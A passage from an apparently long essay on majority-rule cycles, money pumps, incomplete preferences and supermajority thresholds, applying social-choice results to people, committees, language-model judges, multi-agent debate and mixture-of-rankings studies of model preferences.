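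That is a real drawback, but the conflict alone doesn't settle whether to give up transitivity or majority rule. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a parallel dispute about individuals. Colin Blyth had defended choosing whichever of two options is more likely to turn out better, a rule that can produce cycles. John Pratt replied that the cycles were a reason to reject the rule. Bar-Hillel and Margalit side with Blyth because they think people have a right to maximise whatever they want. This is easier to accept for a person who bears all the consequences than for a majority that imposes some of them on others.

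Mahendra Prasad tries to keep both majority rule and consistency. In *Resolving Majority Rule’s Irrationality*, he argues that since the 1950s people have understood majority rule as majority preference, but that it can also mean the consent of a majority. He finds this older idea in Locke, Rousseau, Condorcet and Rawls. His example is approval voting, in which each member approves as many options as they like and the option with the most approvals wins. Ordering options by their number of approvals can't produce a cycle. Prasad argues that the standard arguments for majority rule with two options, including May's theorem and the jury theorem, then extend to larger sets of options. He claims only that at least one reading of majority rule avoids cycles, not that approval voting is the only correct reading.

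For the three subagents, approval voting removes the cycle but may not produce a decision. If each approves every option it values at 2 or more, all three options tie with two approvals each. Avoiding the cycle also requires members to apply the same standard whatever options are on offer. If the subagents vote on two options at a time and approve only the better one, approval voting gives the same results as majority voting, and the cycle returns. Prasad's proposal therefore requires members to report which options they find acceptable, which their rankings don't show.

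### Three cases between a person and a group

Amartya Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without knowing the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Suppose a guest takes the small slice of cake when the other slice is medium-sized, but takes the medium slice when there is also a large one. This looks inconsistent until we learn that the guest's rule is never to take the largest slice. Similarly, a group that moves from A to C to B and back to A may be wasting its money, or it may be taking turns.

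Sen also extends Arrow's theorem, showing a similar impossibility without requiring the group's choices to be internally consistent. So even if Buchanan is right, a group can't escape Arrow's problem just by dropping that requirement.

So we need to know what the group's choices are for before we can judge a cycle. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe three cases that are neither purely individual nor purely collective.

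| Case | Who chooses | Whose interests count | Who pays for a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benevolent dictator chooses a social programme | One person | The subjects' | The subjects |
| A panel of doctors chooses a treatment | Several people | The patient's | The patient |
| A novice buys a computer on reviewers' advice | One person | The buyer's | The buyer |

The dictator wants to give the subjects the programme they would have chosen together. Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that if majority rule would be justified for the subjects, it is also justified for the dictator acting on their behalf. A single person may therefore have the same cyclic preferences as a group, for the same reasons.

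The doctors are a group, but they all want what is best for one patient. Bar-Hillel and Margalit conclude that there is "just one utility function" to maximise, so the panel should perhaps meet the standards for an individual. They say the same of a company board that cares only about the company's finances.

Suppose the numbers in the three-subagent example are three doctors' estimates of how many healthy years each treatment would give a patient. Majority voting could switch the patient from A to C to B and back to A, with side effects at every change. But the estimates for each treatment average 2 years. Arrow's objection to adding up different people's utilities doesn't apply, because all the numbers describe the same patient's health. If the panel trusts the doctors equally, it should treat the treatments as equally good, pick one and stay with it.

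Picking an option arbitrarily is harder to defend in politics. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that people often find an arbitrary choice or a lottery politically or morally unacceptable, and that a majority vote at least provides a justification. The patient has no comparable reason to want a vote, because the panel would not be treating treatment B unfairly if it picked A.

The buyer's case is similar. A majority of reviewers may prefer computer A to B, B to C and C to A, but the buyer has no obligation to the reviewers. Following the majority is a shortcut for someone who can't judge the computers. Bar-Hillel and Margalit compare such shortcuts to rounding in arithmetic, which is reasonable if the effort it saves outweighs the harm from its errors. Following the majority once may be sensible, but for a buyer who keeps exchanging computers and pays a fee each time, the harm outweighs the effort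 saved.

So the number of people choosing doesn't determine whether a cycle is a mistake. In the cases of the doctors and the buyer, one person receives all the gains and losses, so we can ask whether a change makes that person better off overall. When the dictator changes the programme, some subjects gain and others lose, so whether the change is an improvement depends on how we weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

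A full cycle with fees leaves everyone worse off by their own standard, so a legislature also has good reason not to pay for one. But it can avoid paying by banning the fees or by ending the debate once it has made a decision, and neither requires a consistent ranking of the options.

### Composite AI systems

We can ask the same two questions about an AI system made of voting parts. Suppose three models design a program for a user who pays for every rewrite, and the models choose between two designs at a time by majority vote. If they switch from design A to C to B and back to A, the user has paid for three rewrites and gained nothing.

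This system resembles the panel of doctors because the models' rankings matter only as evidence of what would serve the user. An outvoted model therefore has no claim to a turn at getting its way unless it has interests of its own. The user needs the whole system to choose well, and can reasonably demand that it stop cycling even if each model is consistent.

Now suppose the models represent three housemates who disagree about how to use the spare room. This system resembles a legislature, as did the bargaining experiment in which GPT-4.1 represented three groups with different payoffs. Each model should be consistent on behalf of its own housemate. But there may be no single ranking of uses that is best for all three, and taking turns with the room may be fairer than choosing one use permanently.

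Some systems fall between these two. One user may want a program that is fast, cheap and private, and have a separate model judge each aim. The user still bears all the harm from a cycle, but the models' rankings don't show how much speed the user would give up for privacy. Buchanan and Tullock grant that it can make sense to speak of collective rationality when members share their goals and accept a way to settle conflicts between them. Here the user would have to provide the way to settle conflicts, for example by saying how much each aim matters.

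The housemates might also pay all their bills from one account. A seller who charges for each change of plan then takes money from all of them. They all have an interest in keeping that money, but this doesn't make them agree on how to rank the plans for the room.

### Whether coherence applies to the whole or the parts

These cases suggest that coherence arguments apply to the whole system when it serves one person who bears all the losses. When the parts represent different people, the arguments apply to each part, and the whole is subject to a weaker requirement not to waste what its members share.

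A defender of the stricter view could reply that a money pump empties the housemates' account as fast as a single user's, and that a system that keeps paying for cycles will have less to spend than one that doesn't. This would be true even if, as Buchanan argues, groups have no preferences of their own.

This is a good reason to avoid the loss, but a group can avoid it and still have cyclic majority preferences, as the foresighted subagents do under a fixed amendment agenda. The agenda setter can still influence which option they choose, however. To remove that influence, the group would need something closer to Arrow's path independence, which its members may want for their own reasons.

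Someone who thinks only the individual members need consistent preferences could reply that even the three models working for one user are separate choosers. By Arrow's theorem, they can guarantee a consistent group ranking only by giving up another of his conditions, for example by accepting a dictator. This is a serious objection for the housemates, because a dictator would leave two people without a say. It has much less force when the models serve one user. If one model is clearly the best judge of designs, the designer can let it decide everything, and the user may be better off.

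## Evidence of internal voting in people and in AI systems

The money-pump argument for committees applies to a single person or AI model only if that person or model chooses as though its parts held majority votes. Kenneth May thought that people's choices could work this way. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he argued that people who judge by many criteria can be expected to have circular preferences, which no utility function can represent.

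Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe an experiment in which May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage candidates.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

The candidates' rankings on the three traits match the three subagents' rankings of their options. A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. Seventeen students preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, and none chose the opposite cycle. If the 17 had been careless, and carelessness was equally likely to produce either cycle, the chance of all 17 choosing this one would be 1 in 131,072.

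The direction of the circle also counts against another explanation. The psychologist Amos Tversky described a rule in which people compare the most important trait first and go on to the next only if the difference is small. A student who considered intelligence, then looks, then wealth could choose A over C for intelligence, B over A for looks and C over B for wealth, but nobody chose that circle. Tversky's rule can't produce the other circle, in which the best candidate on each trait loses to the worst one, because on the first trait with a large enough difference to decide a choice, the best candidate would beat the worst.

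Still, 45 of the 62 students ranked the candidates consistently, and 21 of those ranked them from most to least intelligent. Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that people can weigh one trait against another, and are more inclined to do so once they notice that their choices form a cycle. The choices were also hypothetical.

### Voting in one's head

The parts of a person may each have an ideal point instead of a ranking. Someone looking for a flat might want one combination of size and distance from work as a parent, another as a commuter and a third as a saver. *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences* (Feld and Grofman, 1990) models such a person as choosing whichever option is closer to a majority of their ideal points.

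Here the members of the roads-and-schools committee are parts of one person, but the geometry is the same. Feld and Grofman call the counterpart of the yolk the person's shell. As with the yolk, an option always beats any other that is more than 2r farther from the shell's centre, where r is the shell's radius.

This limits which options can form a cycle. Three options ranked by their distance from the centre can form a cycle only if each is at most 2r farther out than the one before it. Feld and Grofman also show that the centre of the circle through all three options must lie within r/sin(α/2) of the shell's centre, where α is the smallest angle of the triangle that the options form. For an equilateral triangle, this limit is 2r.

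The options in a cycle can be far apart. The last two proposals on the roads-and-schools path are 15.7 million apart, on opposite sides of the centre, but their distances from the centre differ by only 2 million. A person with a small shell could therefore cycle among three very different flats that suit them about equally well, but not among a good flat, a mediocre one and a terrible one. Feld and Grofman compare this with tennis, where the top player might lose to someone ranked close behind but would be very unlikely to lose to number 100.

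A longer chain of choices can still lead a person far from the centre, as it led the committee. Feld and Grofman expect most people's shells to be small, which would make such a chain long, but they give no measurements. They also prove that if every member of a group has preferences of this kind, the group's majority preference is of this kind too. A committee of people who each vote in their heads therefore has a shell of its own.

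### Changing one's mind or going in circles

May's students compared each pair only once, which leaves another possibility. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates it with a student, Jim, who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

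She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and she always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught. Her ranking is consistent on each day, but her choices look circular across the three days. The three rankings are again those of the three subagents, but here the subagents take turns deciding instead of voting.

Someone whose ranking varies like this still has to satisfy a condition, the triangle inequality. For any three options,

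P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

where P is the probability of each choice. Jim's advisor just meets it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another advisor in the story chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices form no cycle, yet they add up to 1.1. If he ranks A above B on 90% of days and B above C on 90%, both must hold on at least 80% of days, so a consistent ranking each day would make him choose A over C at least that often.

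Changing rankings could also explain May's result. Suppose each student judged every pair by one trait, picked at random each time. The chance of the circle that May observed would then be 8/27, or about 18 of the 62 students, and the chance of the opposite circle would be 1/27, or about two students. May found 17 of the first and none of the second. Only nine students would be expected to rank the candidates by intelligence, and 21 did, but that number fits if about 14 students always used intelligence and the rest picked traits at random. This mixture would still produce about 14 circles. We therefore can't tell from May's data whether students combined the traits by majority vote or used one trait at a time.

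Repeated choices can provide evidence of internal voting. A person whose traits vote would choose A over B every time, B over C every time and C over A every time. The left side of the triangle inequality would then be 2, far above the limit.

Regenwetter and colleagues found few violations of the triangle inequalities. They first reanalysed an influential 1969 experiment in which Tversky selected eight of 18 volunteers who seemed prone to circular choices, and had them choose 20 times between each pair from a set of five gambles. Only one of the eight violated the inequalities to a statistically significant degree. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with three sets of gambles and 18 people, whom they did not select in advance. Two of the 54 tests showed significant violations, both by the same person. They also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled many people's choices,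 including May's, and found four significant violations, about as many as chance alone would produce.

The test could have missed some violations. When Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 choosers who broke the inequalities in various ways, the test detected about 77% of them. It also can't detect an internal vote that happens to produce no cycle. The results are therefore evidence that few people have stable circular preferences over such gambles, but they aren't evidence that people never decide by internal vote.

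*An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2008) looked for the cycles that majority rule predicts. The study presented the same choices more than once and used the reversals to estimate how often people made errors. Very few people repeated a circular pattern. *Transitive Mate Preferences* (Wang, He and He) returned to romantic partners, this time with repeated choices. It compared four models that require consistent preferences with four that allow cycles, and the consistent models explained the choices better overall.

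The difference between voting and taking turns also matters for money pumps. If the subagents vote, the setter can sell each move round the cycle at the first attempt. If a randomly chosen subagent decides each time, the agent accepts two offers in three on average, so a full circle takes an average of 4.5 offers. The setter doesn't need a cycle, since a person who prefers A half the time and B the other half may pay to switch in both directions. Such payments can be sensible, though. Jim's advisor might pay to move a meeting because a different place is better for her on a different day.

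### Several rankings in one language model

Language models also give different answers to the same question, and their answers can form cycles. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) investigated whether several consistent rankings could explain this. They tested seven models with publicly available weights and 7 to 35 billion parameters, all small compared with the leading models of late 2026.

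In each of four tasks, each model compared every pair from a set of 50 items. Two tasks involved value judgements: which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two pedestrians a self-driving car should sacrifice. The other two had correct answers: which of two American cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Chawla and colleagues varied the wording of the question, showed each pair in both orders and labelled the items with random letters, because wording, order and labels can all influence a model's answer.

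Some of the answers were circular. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The usual explanation is that a model has one ranking and makes random errors. In the standard version, each item has a score, each comparison adds independent random noise to both scores, and the model picks the item with the higher total. This implies a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If the model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time, because A and C have the largest gap in score.

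Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models' choices fell short of this condition, then compared them with 1,000 sets of answers simulated from the single noisy ranking that best fitted each model's data. In nearly every case, the real answers fell significantly further short than the simulated ones. The difference remained when they analysed each combination of wording and order separately, but its size varied greatly. It was about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the pedestrians and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on the cities.

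Choices can violate this condition without forming a cycle. In the example, picking A over C 75% of the time would violate it even though A wins every comparison it should. The test also assumes that the noise is the same for all items, so a model with one ranking could fail it if its choices were much noisier for some items than for others.

### The mixture model

As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues fitted a model with up to five rankings, which they call components. For each comparison, it draws one component at random and uses that component's scores to choose between the items. The probability of choosing item i over item j is

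P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ))].

Here πₖ is the weight of component k, the probability of drawing it, and θᵢₖ is its score for item i. With probability αₖ, the component chooses either item with equal probability. Otherwise, the larger the difference between the two scores, the more likely it is to choose the higher-scoring item.

Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights as an effective number of components, exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ). Three components with equal weights count as 3, while weights of 98%, 1% and 1% count as about 1.1. The table shows their estimates. An asterisk means that the fitting procedure did not converge properly, so the number is less reliable.

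| Model | Pedestrians | Jokes | Cities | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

Estimates close to five also need caution. When Chawla and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data with a known number of components, it recovered up to four well but did worse with five, the most it allows.

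The extra components can also improve predictions for pairs not used in fitting. When Chawla and colleagues held back a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest, the mixture usually did at least as well as a single ranking. It improved most on the pedestrian and half-life data.

But a mixture of rankings can't explain every violation of strong stochastic transitivity. Gemma 4 31B has only one component on the pedestrian task, yet its choices there still fall short of strong stochastic transitivity by about three percentage points more than a single noisy ranking predicts.

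The results for cities show that a component doesn't have to represent a value or a goal. Denver is the 19th largest American city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it third in two components with a combined weight of 41% and 41st in its dominant component. These components are conflicting mistakes about one fact, whereas the traits in May's experiment disagreed because the candidates had different strengths.

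Chawla and colleagues suggest that models acquire several rankings because they learn from the writing of millions of people with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many more. They describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts", but stress that models only behave as if they had several rankings, and that this behavior implies nothing about the internal mechanism. Nobody has yet checked the component rankings against a model's internal activity or written reasoning. The rankings are therefore weaker evidence of subagents than the word "parliament" suggests.

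### One answer or the majority of many

The mixture model differs from a parliament because its components don't vote. When a user asks for one answer, the model draws one component, and that component alone determines the answer.

Someone who collects many answers to the same question and keeps the most common one is holding a vote. Suppose a model has three equally weighted components, each of which has one subagent's ranking and always picks the option it ranks higher. The table shows how the result depends on the number of answers collected for each comparison.

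| Answers per comparison | Chance that A beats B | Chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 29.6% |
| 3 | 74.1% | 40.6% |
| 11 | 87.8% | 67.7% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Taking more answers makes each comparison more reliable, but it also makes the cycle appear more reliably. If the model answers with a single word, software that always selects the most probable word has the same effect. People often do this to make a model's behaviour predictable, but here it would make a model that sometimes chooses in a cycle do so every time.

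The vote is weighted, so a component with more than half the weight and clear preferences wins every comparison, and there is no cycle. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their model to many different people's answers about the pedestrians. A component that protects children and pregnant women had 59% of the weight, and one that protects doctors and executives had 26%. The first would win every vote if both always followed their rankings.

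We can't tell from the effective number of components whether this happens. A model with one component at 51% and four that share the rest equally has an effective number of 3.9, about the same as GPT-OSS 20B on the pedestrians, but its majority preference would be consistent. A nearly indifferent component also has less influence than its weight suggests, because it chooses the two options almost equally often.

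In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave Tversky's gambles and similar ones to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They tested directly whether each model's majority choices were free of cycles. They also used the same triangle inequalities as Regenwetter and colleagues to test whether a mixture of consistent rankings could produce each model's choices. With ten models, five sets of gambles and six ways of writing the amounts and probabilities, there were 300 tests of each kind.

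Song and colleagues found substantial evidence of a majority cycle in only one test. In ten tests, they found substantial evidence of choices that no mixture could produce. All 11 failures came from models with extra training to hold conversations or follow instructions, and seven came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the question gave probabilities as percentages and put dollar signs before the amounts.

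This is consistent with the results of Chawla and colleagues, whose test rules out a single noisy ranking but not a mixture of rankings. Together, the studies suggest that such mixtures may be common in small models, while stable majority cycles are much rarer, at least for simple gambles. However, the Llama models are old and had to answer without reasoning first.

### Circular verdicts by language-model judges

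Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, usually by showing it two answers and asking which is better. Chawla and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Yi Xu and others found that such judges can have circular preferences, and that the rankings then depend on the baseline, the system with which the judge compares all the others.

Suppose a judge prefers system A's answers to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. If the evaluator uses B as the baseline, A ranks first because it beats B while C loses to B. With C as the baseline, B ranks first, and with A as the baseline, C does. Whoever picks the baseline therefore has the same power as an agenda setter who picks the order of votes, even if nobody intended to give them that power.

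Other researchers have developed ways to remove such cycles and recover a stable ranking. That makes sense if a cycle is an error, as it would be for answers to a mathematics problem. But if the judge is comparing three essays, one clearer, one more accurate and one more original, the cycle may come from the criteria, as in May's table. Removing it then means deciding how much each criterion matters.

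### Where AI systems vote

Some AI systems vote openly. In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, covers work up to February 2025 and finds that most of these systems reach a final answer by majority vote, by a judge's decision or by continuing until no model disagrees. Many limit the number of rounds in case the models never agree.

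In a typical vote of this kind, each model submits one answer and the most common answer wins. The models don't compare answers in pairs, so cycles don't arise, and there is no order of votes for anyone to manipulate. The first premise of the money-pump argument is therefore false for this form of voting, which may be the most familiar one in AI.

These systems also mostly vote on facts. The studies that Tillmann reviews usually score a system by whether its answer matches a known correct one, so we can measure which method of deciding is right most often. For such questions, the jury theorem is a better guide than Arrow's theorem. Tillmann argues that Arrow's theorem implies that no optimal method exists if we regard the models' answers as preferences.

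It also helps explain why extra votes sometimes add little. One group that Tillmann cites took up to 40 answers per question and used the majority answer, without debate. Accuracy rose steadily but modestly. If each of 39 voters were independently right 70% of the time on every question, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. But a model that is right 70% of the time overall may be almost always right on some questions and usually wrong on others. On the questions it usually gets wrong, taking more answers from the same model only makes its usual mistake more likely to win the vote. Using different models can help because they may make different mistakes, and in some studies this was the main source of improvement.

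Debate can weaken the independence that the jury theorem requires, since the models read one another's answers before they vote. In several studies, accuracy peaked after two to four rounds of debate and then fell slightly. In another design, a language model acting as secretary can remove participants that disagree with the emerging consensus. This control over who votes differs from setting the agenda, but it can also decide a close vote.

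Pairwise votes are more likely when a panel of models judges open-ended work. One system that Tillmann describes uses a majority vote to choose between answers to open-ended questions, but averages the panel members' scores when the task calls for a number. Averages always produce a consistent ranking, possibly with ties. But if three judges vote on pairs of essays, and each gives the most weight to a different quality, their votes can form the same cycle as the three subagents' votes. Tillmann reports that three or four participants is often the best size for a debate. Three is also the smallest number of voters that can produce a majority cycle without ties.

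Modular reinforcement learning splits an agent into modules, one for each goal. Each module learns how good every action is for its own goal, such as finding food or avoiding danger, and an arbitrator combines the modules' preferences to choose the agent's next action. Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas applied Arrow's theorem to this design in 2006. The theorem fits this design better than it fits a debate about a mathematics problem, because the modules may disagree even when each is right about its own goal.

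The table sorts these systems by what they vote on and by who controls the comparisons.

| System | Facts or preferences | Who fixes the order of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Many answers from one model, most common answer wins | Mostly facts | Nobody, since there is only one vote |
| Multi-agent debate with a final vote | Mostly facts | Nobody, but the designer sets the number of rounds |
| Panel of judges comparing pairs | Either, depending on the task | Whoever chooses the pairs or the baseline |
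| Language-model committee with a proposer | Preferences | The proposer |
| Modular reinforcement learning | Preferences | The designer of the arbitrator, if it compares actions in pairs |

A system can move from one row to another without any change to its models. A developer might first ask several models which program passes a test, and later ask the same models which of two working programs is better. The answer to the second question may depend on the user's priorities. If the software also compares each winner with the next program, the order in which it loads the programs is an agenda.

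## Unanimity, vetoes and supermajorities

The order in which software loads competing programs matters only if the models can keep replacing one winner with another. A developer can make replacement harder by requiring more than a bare majority. The strictest requirement is unanimity, under which a group leaves the status quo only if no member objects and at least one member gains.

A group can't go round a cycle if it switches options only when no member loses and at least one gains. If it returned to its first option, any member who had gained along the way would also have had to lose at some step, and would have vetoed that step. A seller can't get around this by charging fees for the switches, because everyone who paid would end up with the same option and less money, which is also a loss.

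The table shows how each possible move would change the value that the three subagents get.

| Proposed move | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Subagent 3 | Who vetoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | −2 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| C to B | +1 | +1 | −2 | 3 |
| B to A | +1 | −2 | +1 | 2 |
| A to B | −1 | +2 | −1 | 1 and 3 |
| B to C | −1 | −1 | +2 | 1 and 2 |
| C to A | +2 | −1 | −1 | 2 and 3 |

A majority would accept each of the top three moves, which make up the cycle, but each move has one opponent, who is enough to block it. The subagents therefore keep whichever option they already have and pay nothing.

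The pumps that worked on foresighted majorities also fail when every member has a veto. Any member can keep the group at the status quo without a fee by always voting no, so nobody who looks ahead will accept a plan that leaves them worse off than the status quo. In the upfront pump, subagent 1 can use its veto to protect A for free. The three-day plan is also safe, because each of its three changes has an opponent who can veto it.

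### Incomplete preferences

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* uses unanimous committees to challenge the familiar argument that an agent must either maximise a utility function or throw away resources. His pizza committee accepts either topping in place of plain cheese, and both toppings in place of one, but never swaps one topping for the other. It doesn't maximise a utility function, and it doesn't throw away resources either.

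The committee has incomplete preferences, which neither rank the two toppings nor treat them as equally good. If it were indifferent, it would swap one topping for the other in return for any small bonus. Suppose the bonus is a free drink, which both members like, though less than their own topping. The committee won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms and a drink, so a utility function would have to rate pepperoni at least as highly as mushrooms and a drink, and therefore above mushrooms alone. But the committee won't swap mushrooms for pepperoni and a drink either, so the function would also have to rate mushrooms above pepperoni, which is a contradiction.

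Wentworth also argues the converse, that a unanimous committee can represent any preferences without cycles if there are finitely many options. The method is to score every option on several scales, so that the system prefers X to Y exactly when X is at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. Each scale serves as one subagent's utility function. The pizzas need two scales, with plain cheese at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushrooms at (0, 1) and both toppings at (1, 1).

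This covers some choices that look inconsistent from outside, such as preferring New York to Boston after arriving from Washington but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. The inconsistency disappears if we treat "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" as different states. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where past trades determine how much wealth each trader has, and so how the market as a whole responds to the next offer. When a reader suggested that an agent could notice it was going in circles and stop, Wentworth replied that such an agent has a memory, which changes with each trade, so it never fully returns to its earlier state.

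Another reader worked through several examples and concluded that the results came entirely from the unanimity requirement, not from the subagents. Wentworth largely agreed that the results come mostly from how the subagents interact, but added that they don't need a formal vote. Traders in a market can each refuse a deal that affects their own goods, and they don't mind what others do with theirs, so the market behaves like a unanimous committee.

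A theorem David McGarvey published in 1953 implies that consistent voters can produce any pattern of majority results, including cycles. To make X beat Y, we add two voters. One ranks X first, Y second and the other options after them. The other voter ranks those other options first, in reverse order, followed by X and then Y. Both prefer X to Y, and they cancel each other out on every other pair. We can then add two more voters for each further result we want. So we can't infer from the consistency of a system's subagents whether it will cycle unless we also know its aggregation rule.

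### Between majority and unanimity

A group can often rule out cycles with less than unanimity. Suppose there are n voters and m options, and each change needs q votes. A cycle through all the options has m steps. As in the earlier count for three voters, a consistent voter can't support every step, so the voters can cast at most n(m − 1) votes in favour, while the cycle needs at least mq. It follows that no cycle is possible if

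q > n(m − 1)/m.

This condition also excludes shorter cycles, which are possible only at lower thresholds. It is exact because, if q is any lower, we can spread the no votes evenly enough for every step to pass. MacIver (2017) does this with rotated rankings like those of the three subagents. Each option then beats the next with 1 − 1/m of the votes, so no fixed supermajority short of unanimity prevents cycles for every number of options.

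| Options | Share of votes to exceed | Votes needed out of 12 | Votes needed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 9 | 67 |
| 4 | 75% | 10 | 76 |
| 6 | 83.3% | 11 | 84 |
| 12 | 91.7% | 12 | 92 |
| 100 | 99% | 12 | 100 |

Suppose someone compares options on twelve equally important dimensions and chooses whichever is better on at least eleven. Bar-Hillel and Margalit warn that even this strict rule can produce a cycle once there are twelve options, which matches the formula. The dimensions are the voters, so n is 12 and q is 11. With eleven options, the limit is 12 × 10/11, or about 10.9, so eleven votes are enough to prevent a cycle. With twelve options, the limit is exactly 11, so q no longer exceeds it.

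When there are at least as many options as voters, only a unanimity rule is guaranteed to prevent cycles. The three subagents have no intermediate rule to try, because requiring two votes allows their cycle and the only stricter requirement is all three.

A threshold above the limit also stops the money pump. Anyone who pays to move from X to Y must prefer Y to X without the fee, so charging voters for each step around a full cycle would require a cycle of q-vote majorities. The upfront pump needs the same cycle, because foresighted voters pay to keep A only if they expect a series of such majorities to take it away.

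Some groups give certain members extra votes or a veto, so the number of members in favour doesn't settle whether a proposal passes. For these groups we can use the Nakamura number. A winning coalition is a set of members who can together force a change, and the Nakamura number is the size of the smallest collection of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them. Kenjiro Nakamura's 1979 theorem implies that a cycle is possible only if there are at least that many options.

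The reason is again that nobody can support every step of a cycle without having circular preferences. Each step needs a winning coalition behind it, so the coalitions behind a cycle can't all share a member. When each change needs q votes, a winning coalition can leave out n − q members, so the Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up. It is 3 for the three subagents under majority rule and 12 for the eleven-out-of-twelve rule. If some member belongs to every winning coalition, the number is infinite, and the group can't cycle however many options it has.

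### Thresholds in a space of options

A space contains infinitely many options, so the formula above seems to require unanimity. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, asks instead when a group is sure to have at least one unbeaten option. With d dimensions, the condition is

q > nd/(d + 1).

Greenberg's threshold is more than half the votes on a line, more than two-thirds on a plane and more than three-quarters in three dimensions. In d dimensions, it is the same as the limit for d + 1 separate options. *Bounds for the Nakamura Number* explains the link by reducing Greenberg's result to calculating the Nakamura number of a rule that requires q votes. Greenberg assumes that the space is bounded, includes its edges and has no holes or dents. He also assumes that members' preferences are continuous and that no member likes a compromise between two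 options less than both of them.

Miller shows that the worst case on a plane has a third of the members at or beyond each corner of a triangle. The roads-and-schools committee has this arrangement. From any point in the triangle, some move gets the votes of two out of three members, so only unanimity guarantees an unbeaten point.

Most groups need a much smaller majority. Miller generated 435 ideal points by computer, the number of members in the US House of Representatives. Greenberg's condition requires 291 votes for a group of this size, but an unbeaten point existed with a threshold of only 230, 12 more than a simple majority. The same was true when the members formed two opposing clusters.

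Even when one option is unbeaten, the others can form a cycle, as Fiorina and Shepsle's example showed. Their rule required three of the four votes, but ruling out a cycle of four options with four voters requires all four.

### The 64% rule

Greenberg's threshold approaches unanimity as the number of dimensions grows, because it has to work for every possible arrangement of members. In *Aggregation and Social Choice*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) consider only some arrangements. Under their conditions, the mean voter's favourite option is unbeaten in any number of dimensions if a change needs 64% of the votes.

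Their original 1988 version assumes Euclidean preferences and a continuous distribution of ideal points over a region without holes or dents. The density must be concave, which means that the density halfway between any two places in the region is at least the average of the densities at those places. This rules out separate clusters of opinion with few people in between. The 1991 version covers a much wider range of cases.

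To see where the number comes from, suppose someone proposes a change from the mean ideal point to another point. The supporters all lie beyond the line midway between the two points, so there are fewer of them than there are people on that side of a parallel line through the mean. If the ideal points are spread evenly over the region, the share of people on one side of a line through the mean is at most

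1 − (d/(d + 1))ᵈ.

For other concave densities, d + 1 replaces d in this formula. In both cases the share rises towards 1 − 1/e (about 63.2%) as d grows, so it never reaches 64%.

| Dimensions | Greenberg's limit | Even spread | Any concave density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% | 61.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 63.2% | 63.2% |

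The last column starts above 50% because the mean member of a lopsided group isn't the median member.

Medieval Venice used a similar threshold. From 1268, electing a doge required 25 votes from a final panel of 41 (61%). Coggins and Perali (1998), in *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, find that this requirement agrees with Caplin and Nalebuff's formula.

The 64% rule is less useful for a handful of subagents, because their ideal points can't form a continuous distribution. In the roads-and-schools committee, the mean ideal point is the centre of the triangle, and the first proposal on the path away from it won two of the three votes, or 66.7%, which is enough to pass under the rule.

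### Who gets the vetoes

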